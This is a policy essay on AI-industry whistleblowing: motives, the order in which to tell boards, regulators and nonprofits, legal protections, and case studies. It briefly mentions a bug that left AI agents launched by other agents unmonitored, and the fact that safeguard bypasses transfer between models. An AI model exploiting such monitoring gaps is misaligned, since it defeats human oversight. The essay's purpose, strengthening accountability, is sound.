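Equity discourages employees from reporting mainly because they would lose more money if dismissed. Suppose the invented evaluator owns $1 million of her company's shares, and news of the unfinished test would reduce their value by 1%. She would lose $10,000 from the fall in price, but could lose far more if the company dismissed her. According to the pay figures that Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic's engineers, about $245,000 to $317,000 of a typical year's pay is equity. An employee who leaves usually forfeits any equity she has not yet earned.

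Conflicts of interest also affect which reports arrive. People who have resigned, sold their shares or fallen out with their managers have less to lose, so they are more likely to come forward than contented colleagues who saw the same thing. Recipients should therefore expect many reporters to have a grievance. Sometimes the reported misconduct caused the grievance, as when a manager overrules a safety researcher and then sidelines her for objecting.

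Other interests could lead insiders to overstate a concern or could affect when they report it. An insider with a job offer from a competitor might report just before her employer launches a product. Someone hoping for an award from the Securities and Exchange Commission might wait until the violation, and the penalty, had grown, which is one reason the agency reduces awards for unreasonable delay.

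Firm views about AI can distort a report even when the person reporting has nothing to gain. Someone convinced that the technology will end in catastrophe might assume that a manager stopped a test to hide the results, when the manager had only run out of computing time. A colleague who believed that their company was the most careful in the industry might never ask why the test was stopped. Daniel Kokotajlo's willingness to risk nearly $2 million in equity was good evidence that he believed what he said about OpenAI, though he could still have been mistaken.

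Most modern whistleblower laws protect a report regardless of its motive. The preamble to the EU's Whistleblower Directive says that motives should be irrelevant to protection. Britain dropped its good-faith requirement in 2013, although a tribunal can still cut a claimant's compensation by up to a quarter if she reported in bad faith. Ganz and Koch recommend the same approach for AI and warn that employers often use a whistleblower's mixed motives to defeat valid claims.

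The main reason for this approach is that the public needs the information regardless of why someone provided it. If the safety report is false, the Attorney General can correct it just as well whether the employee who helps is angry or selfless. Motives are also hard to prove and usually mixed. If protection depended on them, a company could turn a retaliation case into an examination of the employee's character, and employees who had complained about their managers would be afraid to report.

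A law that ignores motive also protects some spiteful people, but they still need reasonable grounds for what they say. The federal trade-secret immunity is stricter. An insider who also wanted to help her next employer could lose the immunity, because she would not have disclosed the secret solely to report a suspected violation.

Recipients may still consider motive when they decide how much to rely on the reporter's word. If the evaluator had quarrelled with the manager, the Attorney General's staff should be wary of her account of why he stopped the test. But they would have no reason to doubt job records they had obtained directly from the company. She would do best to mention the quarrel at the start, since the company would bring it up later.

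### Whether several recipients correct one another

Under parallel disclosure, a board inclined to play down a danger and a campaigning nonprofit inclined to exaggerate it could balance each other, but only if their errors are separate. Suppose the true chance that the missing runs would have changed the safety report's conclusion is 60%. The board's estimate is 15 percentage points too low because of its interests, the nonprofit's is 15 points too high, and the regulator is unbiased. None of them has the expertise to judge the test, so each asks a specialist.

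| Recipient | Estimate if the specialists are unbiased | Estimate if all ask one specialist who is 20 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 45% | 25% |
| Regulator | 60% | 40% |
| Nonprofit | 75% | 55% |
| Average | 60% | 40% |

The opposing biases of the board and the nonprofit cancel out in both columns, but the specialist's error remains. Comparing the estimates would not expose that error, because the recipients disagree by the same amount as before. They might even take their disagreement as a sign that they reached their views independently.

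Two recipients of the same AI safety disclosure could easily rely on the same specialist. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, so if an insider reported to both, the office might ask METR what the evidence meant. The research on how to check AI companies also comes from overlapping groups of people. Sophie Williams of GovAI, a research centre, contributed to the Carnegie report and co-wrote the papers on embedded assessments (Charnock and colleagues) and compliance reviews (Homewood and colleagues). Chen, Ziosi and Kevin Wei worked on both the Carnegie report and the compliance paper. An official who noticed that all three works favoured outside evaluation might overestimate how many independent opinions supported it.

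Shared funding can have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants to the research nonprofit from Coefficient Giving that total at least $34.6 million between March 2025 and October 2026. The funder may never have tried to influence a finding. But two organisations that relied on the same donor for most of their income would both have a reason to avoid conclusions the donor disliked, so consulting the second would do little to correct the first. The same is true of two evaluators who need access to the same company. Recipients also cannot correct an insider's mistakes if she is their only source.

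An insider can look for recipients whose income, advisers and access come from different sources. Homewood and colleagues suggest such a pairing for compliance reviews, in which a large accounting firm works with a specialist AI evaluator. The accountants may want future fees from the company, but they don't need AI safety donors or access to models for research. The evaluator can judge technical claims that the accountants would have to take on trust. The company could still influence both if it chose and paid them, so the state should choose and pay them instead.

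## Telling every recipient at once or one after another

Reporting a concern to recipients with separate interests can make it more likely that somebody acts on it, whichever order they hear it in. The order affects how soon each recipient can start responding and how many people know about the report in the meantime. It also determines whether the company gets a chance to fix the problem before outsiders are involved.

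### A model with three recipients

Suppose an insider's concern is sound, and a board has a 30% chance of acting on it, a regulator 40% and an independent third party 20%. The third party might act by publishing an assessment. All the figures in this model are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI companies.

If the three decide independently, the chance that none acts is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 66%. But if the board and the third party would act only in cases where the regulator would, telling them leaves that chance at 40%. This could happen if both waited to see what the regulator did.

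An insider who tells the three recipients one after another, moving on whenever one declines, also has a 66% chance that somebody acts. Parallel disclosure raises that chance only if something would go wrong during the sequence, such as her losing heart. If she had a one-in-three chance of giving up after each refusal, the chance that somebody acts would fall to about 52%.

Telling everyone at once has a similar weakness, because each recipient may wait for the others to act. If knowing about the other two made each recipient a quarter less likely to act, the chance would fall from 66% to 54%. The insider can reduce this risk by asking each recipient for something only it can do. For example, she could ask the board to correct a document and the regulator to demand the records.

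Now suppose each recipient has a 5% chance of leaking something that identifies her. If she tells all three, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Telling them one at a time lowers it to about 10%, because 58% of the time one of the first two acts and she never has to tell the third. The real difference may be larger, since questions from several recipients can narrow the set of people who could be the source even if no recipient leaks.

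Time makes a bigger difference. Suppose the company will release a model in two weeks and the board's review takes three months. If the insider waits for the review to finish, no outsider hears of the concern until about 11 weeks after the release. If she tells everyone at once, the regulator and the third party can start immediately. Suppose each has a 50% chance of acting before the release, if it acts at all. The chance that at least one acts in time is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%.

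| | All at once | One after another |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody eventually acts, if recipients decide independently | 66% | 66% |
| The same, if the insider may give up after a refusal | 66% | 52% |
| The same, if each recipient relies on the others | 54% | 66% |
| Somebody acts, if the others act only where the regulator would | 40% | 40% |
| A recipient leaks her identity | 14% | 10% |
| Somebody acts before a release in two weeks | 28% | 0% |

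On these figures, waiting for the board lowers the insider's exposure by about four percentage points but removes any chance of action before the release. If nothing irreversible were about to happen, the lower exposure could easily justify waiting.

### The case for telling the company first

A company can often repair a fault faster than an outsider could force it to. METR found a bug at Anthropic that left AI agents launched by other agents unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. A regulator might have needed longer just to establish that it had jurisdiction. But Anthropic had invited METR in, and fixing a bug costs far less than withdrawing a profitable model.

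The company can also clear up a misunderstanding. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Debevoise, points out that whistleblowers may have valid concerns but not know what else the company had to weigh, and recommends explaining those other considerations to them. In the invented example, the computing engineer might learn in an afternoon that another team had finished the test runs elsewhere. If he went to the Attorney General instead, officials might take two weeks to find that out.

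Managers who know that a regulator is involved have a reason to send every question through lawyers, and staff who would have answered a colleague frankly may become guarded. An internal report can sometimes postpone this. But Debevoise advises companies to consider involving lawyers whenever a complaint alleges a breach of the law, and notes that outside lawyers may strengthen a claim of privilege over the investigation. A California employee who names the law she thinks the company broke therefore strengthens her claim to protection under section 1102.5, but also makes it more likely that lawyers will take over.

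Most insiders seem to report their concerns to the company first. About three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first raised their concerns internally. That figure is probably several years old. *Going Darker*, a law review article, found that the SEC left this share out of its 2022 report after publishing it in every earlier one.

The figure shows that someone can report internally and still receive an award. It is poor evidence that internal reports work, because employees whose company fixed the problem would usually have had no reason to go to the SEC and so would not be counted. The figure also leaves out people who gave up after the company ignored them.

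### The case for telling outsiders at once

A company that hears a concern before the other recipients has time to hide the evidence. In 2018, Google employees circulated an internal memo about Dragonfly, a prototype search engine that would have complied with Chinese censorship. According to AIWI's *Jack Poulson*, anonymous insiders told The Intercept that Google's human resources department ordered staff who had opened the memo to delete it, in emails that tracked when each person read them. If a regulator had already held a copy, deleting the employees' copies would have achieved little.

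The company also has time to punish the reporter before anyone outside is watching. AIWI's *Lukasz Krupski* describes a Tesla service engineer in Norway who burned his arm pulling a faulty component out of a car that had caught fire. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, thanked him by email and invited further feedback, so Krupski told him about missing fire extinguishers and flammable items in the service area. Within weeks, he noticed monitoring software on his work laptop. His manager said the emails had caused problems, and the company moved him to a less visible position and officially sanctioned him.

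Krupski later found that Tesla had effectively ignored customers' complaints about cars braking or accelerating unpredictably. This time he went straight to two US regulators, in November 2021. By the time Tesla dismissed him the next month, the regulators already had his account.

When each recipient can refer an insider to another, approaching them one at a time may have no obvious end, and delay can do as much damage as hostility. AIWI's *Shane Jones* recounts that Microsoft's incident-reporting system closed the engineer's case about the company's image generator because the content fell outside the system's remit, and referred him to OpenAI's website. He got no response through OpenAI's channel.

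When Microsoft later pointed to its internal channels, Jones replied that he had used them. If he had sent a dated copy to an outside recipient at the start, it would have shown what he reported and when. Parallel disclosure creates such copies automatically, but they all repeat the same account, so they don't count as separate sources.

Telling the board improves the record further. Once directors know that a published safety statement is false, the company will find it harder to claim it left the statement uncorrected in good faith. A court would still have to decide whether leaving a statement in place counts as making it. Even so, an insider who trusts only the regulator has a reason to tell the board as well.

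### Arrangements between the two

In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a tiered procedure for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The evaluators would first report serious findings to a senior employee responsible for safety. Particularly serious or unresolved problems would then go to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government. The evaluators' agreement with the company would specify when they could send the government a largely unredacted account and which agency would receive it.

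The main weakness of this procedure is that someone has to decide that a problem is unresolved. The proposal leaves open which criteria should trigger each step, and evaluators who visit only occasionally may not learn until their next visit that the company did nothing. A deadline at each step would help. Charnock and colleagues also warn that companies may refuse to host evaluators who can report them to the government, so the last step may be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary. They want individual evaluators to keep the right to go to the authorities if the agreed procedure fails.

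European law leaves more of the choice to the insider. Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, governments should encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the problem and the insider does not fear retaliation, but she is also protected if she goes straight to an authority. To be protected when she goes public, she must normally have reported to an authority first and received no appropriate response in time, usually three months. She can skip that step if, for example, she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger.

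Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 sets stricter conditions for disclosures made further from the employer. An employee who tells her employer must reasonably believe that the information points to wrongdoing or danger and that disclosing it is in the public interest. To tell a regulator on an official list, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that regulator's remit.

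A British insider faces still stricter conditions when telling a nonprofit or a journalist. She must not be acting for personal gain, the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances, and she generally needs a specific reason for making it. That reason can be that she reasonably expects her employer to punish her, that she has already told the employer or a listed regulator, or that she expects a cover-up and no listed regulator covers the matter. The Act relaxes these conditions for exceptionally serious failures. She could therefore tell the board and a listed regulator on the same day, but would often be safer telling a nonprofit later.

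In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a security researcher who finds a software flaw tells the vendor privately, often together with a coordinator that passes information between the parties, and sets a date for publication. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes after 45 days, and Google's Project Zero normally gives vendors 90 days. The vendor gets the first chance to fix the flaw but can't postpone publication indefinitely.

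Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommended that anyone able to fix a specific weakness in an AI model hear about it before the public does. This could mean several companies, because a method of bypassing one model's safeguards often works on others. Firms that supplied the training data or built products on the model might also need to know. An insider at one developer would struggle to reach them all, but a coordinator could do it without naming her.

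An insider can set a fixed deadline in the same way but report to a regulator instead of publishing. She might tell the board that she expects a correction within ten days, and leave a sealed report with her lawyer to send if none appears. The lawyer would act as an information escrow, sending the report even if the company had frightened her in the meantime.

The comparison with software has limits. A flaw stays in the code until someone fixes it, but a company can delete the records of a stopped test. Most security researchers also work outside the vendor, so the vendor can't fire them.

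### How American incentives affect the order

In 2024, the US Justice Department began paying people who report certain corporate crimes a share of the money the company forfeits. It pays only for information it does not already have. A company that reports its own misconduct can expect to avoid prosecution if it meets the department's conditions. The law firm Debevoise warned that employees are therefore more likely to go to the department without telling their employer, and that employees and companies each have a reason to report first.

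The department tried to limit this race. According to Mondaq's *DOJ's Much Anticipated Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program*, an employee who reports internally first can still count as the original source if she tells the department within 120 days, and she may receive a larger award for reporting internally. The company also has 120 days from her internal report to report itself, and Sidley's *DOJ Loosens the Whistleblower Program's Bar on "Other Program" Claimants* explains that it can keep its favourable treatment even if she reached the department first. Bloomberg Law quotes the department as saying that it designed the programme to encourage employees to report internally before going outside the company.

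An employee who meets the deadline therefore loses little by going to the company first. She still has some reason to hurry because, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates Part 2* (2025), the department considers whether information was timely, specific and credible when it decides on an award. Telling the company and the department on the same day would remove the risk of missing the deadline and still give the company its 120 days.

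Securities law gives employees a stronger reason to report outside the company early. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018, an employee has had to report to the SEC, not just to her manager, before she can use the protections against retaliation in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the SEC's whistleblower programme. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* concluded that the ruling encourages employees to go to the SEC before, or instead of, their supervisors.

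The SEC also offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million, but an insider would be unwise to choose recipients in the hope of an award. Whistleblower Network News calculated in *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* that only about 16% of final award decisions in 2025 were favourable, down from 35% the year before.

Few AI safety concerns would qualify for either programme. The Justice Department pays for reports of crimes in designated areas, and the SEC pays for reports of securities law breaches. SB 53 offers no award. The evaluator in the invented example might receive an award only if the false safety report had also misled investors or formed part of a federal crime. Otherwise, the order in which she tells recipients depends on her legal protection and on what she wants each of them to do.

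### What happened in 22 cases

AIWI's *Case Studies* covers 22 cases at AI and technology companies, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. None of the six named people is known to have told a board, a regulator and an independent expert body at the same time.

| Whistleblower | Who heard, in order | What changed | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson, Google, 2018 | Managers, then the press and US senators | Google ended Dragonfly after protests by staff and human rights groups | He resigned |
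| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | Managers and colleagues, then the public | Google changed how it reviews sensitive research and handles departures | She lost her job and suffered online abuse |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook, 2021 | A lawyer, then the SEC, Congress and The Wall Street Journal within about two months | Facebook paused a version of Instagram for children, and her evidence informed EU and UK laws | She risked a lawsuit, but Facebook did not sue |
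| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla, 2018–2023 | Musk and managers, then two US regulators, then a newspaper | Tesla recalled two million vehicles amid wider investigations | He lost his job and was still unemployed when AIWI published his case |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft, 2024 | Microsoft, OpenAI and senators, then Microsoft's board and a regulator together | Microsoft blocked some prompts but kept the product available | He kept his job |
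| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | The public, with a complaint to the SEC by other insiders within weeks | OpenAI dropped its restrictive exit agreements | He risked equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth, but kept it |

Haugen came closest to telling several outsiders at once. AIWI's *Frances Haugen* records that she first contacted Whistleblower Aid, whose lawyers helped her secure federal protection and plan the release of tens of thousands of pages. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. The documents made her account hard to dismiss, although Facebook disputed what they showed and pointed out that she had not attended high-level meetings.

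Her choice of recipients also exposed her to a lawsuit. Syracuse Law Review's *Like. Share. Repost. Harm?* explained that the SEC's protections covered her disclosures to the agency and Congress but not to the newspaper. Facebook could therefore have sued her over the same documents she had lawfully given to the government. It did not, perhaps because a lawsuit would have brought more bad publicity, but a less famous insider could not count on the same restraint.

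Jones told Microsoft's board and a regulator on the same day, but his case provides little evidence about the effect of doing so. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that he had begun testing the product the previous November and had already taken his findings to Microsoft's responsible AI office and to executives in charge of the image generator. CNBC reproduced his results and published them on the day he sent the letters. Microsoft blocked some of the prompts soon afterwards, but nobody outside the company knows whether it was responding to its board, the regulator or the press.

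The order of events at OpenAI is also unclear. AIWI dates the complaint to the SEC about the company's agreements to July 2024, a month after the Right to Warn letter. Kohn (2024), a lawyer for the people who complained, wrote in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that they had sent a follow-up letter on 1 July. The original complaint must therefore have been earlier, so the SEC and the public may have heard at almost the same time. OpenAI had already begun to withdraw the agreements in May.

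Four of the six named people first raised their concerns inside their companies, and three of those four left or lost their jobs. The other two, Haugen and Kokotajlo, resigned before they disclosed anything, so their employers could not dismiss them. This difference makes it impossible to tell whether starting inside was itself more dangerous. AIWI's *Timnit Gebru* also describes something closer to a dispute over publishing a research paper than a report to a chosen recipient.

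Most of the 16 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026 reached the public through journalists. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* credits the disclosures with substantial effects. After Reuters obtained a Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, Meta revised its policy and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies.

A case that resembles the invented example had less visible results. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety tests from months to days and had run tests on earlier versions of models than the ones it released. METR corroborated part of the account and Congress took an interest, but AIWI lists no resulting change in the tests. Anyone could read Meta's document and object to it, but judging the OpenAI claims required records that only the company held, which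 a regulator could have demanded.

These cases can't show which order works best, because AIWI chose them from more than 70 that were already public. That excludes problems a company quietly fixed after an internal report, confidential reports to a regulator that led to no action, and parallel disclosures that every recipient ignored. AIWI reports that all six named cases affected the company, but it counts greater public scrutiny as an effect, and a case that attracted no scrutiny would probably never have become known.

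AIWI also did not ask the companies for their side, and some of the anonymous cases barely concern safety, such as one about slow progress on OpenAI's data centres. Adding more public cases would not solve the problem. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes a case missing from AIWI's 22, in which xAI asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to train its model Grok, but the insiders who reported it also went to the press.

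### What the evaluator and the engineer should do

In the invented example, the model is already in use and the false safety report is public. If the evaluator told only the board and waited three months, the model would stay in use, the report would stay uncorrected, and the manager would have time to alter the records. If she told only the Attorney General, the public might wait months for a correction that the board could make in a day. She has good reason to tell the board and the Attorney General on the same day, after taking legal advice and asking experts a general question about unfinished tests.

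She can use the model to decide whether to give a nonprofit the full account at the same time. If she tells only the board and the Attorney General, the chance that at least one of them acts is 58%, assuming they decide independently, and the chance of a leak is just under 10%. Adding the nonprofit would raise these figures to 66% and 14%, and California law probably does not protect a report to it. She could reasonably wait a month before involving the nonprofit, then ask lawyers at an organisation such as Psst to take up the case if neither the board nor the Attorney General has responded.

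If she had strong reason to think that managers would destroy records, she could tell the Attorney General a few days before the board. The state could then order the company to preserve its testing records before anyone there knew of her report. But the Attorney General's staff might not read her message in time, so she should set a date for telling the board and keep to it.

The engineer should ask internally first because he does not know whether another team finished the runs. He could ask the testing team where it keeps the complete results, which somebody who maintains the computing clusters might ask anyway. If the answer showed that no complete results existed, he could report to the board and the Attorney General at the same time, as the evaluator would.

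The evaluator's choice would have been different two weeks before the release. The company had not yet published a false statement, so the Attorney General would have had less to pursue and the evaluator would have had weaker protection. Only the company could have finished the test in time. The evaluator could have asked the board for an answer within five days, which would have left nine days to warn the Attorney General if the company's safety framework required the test.
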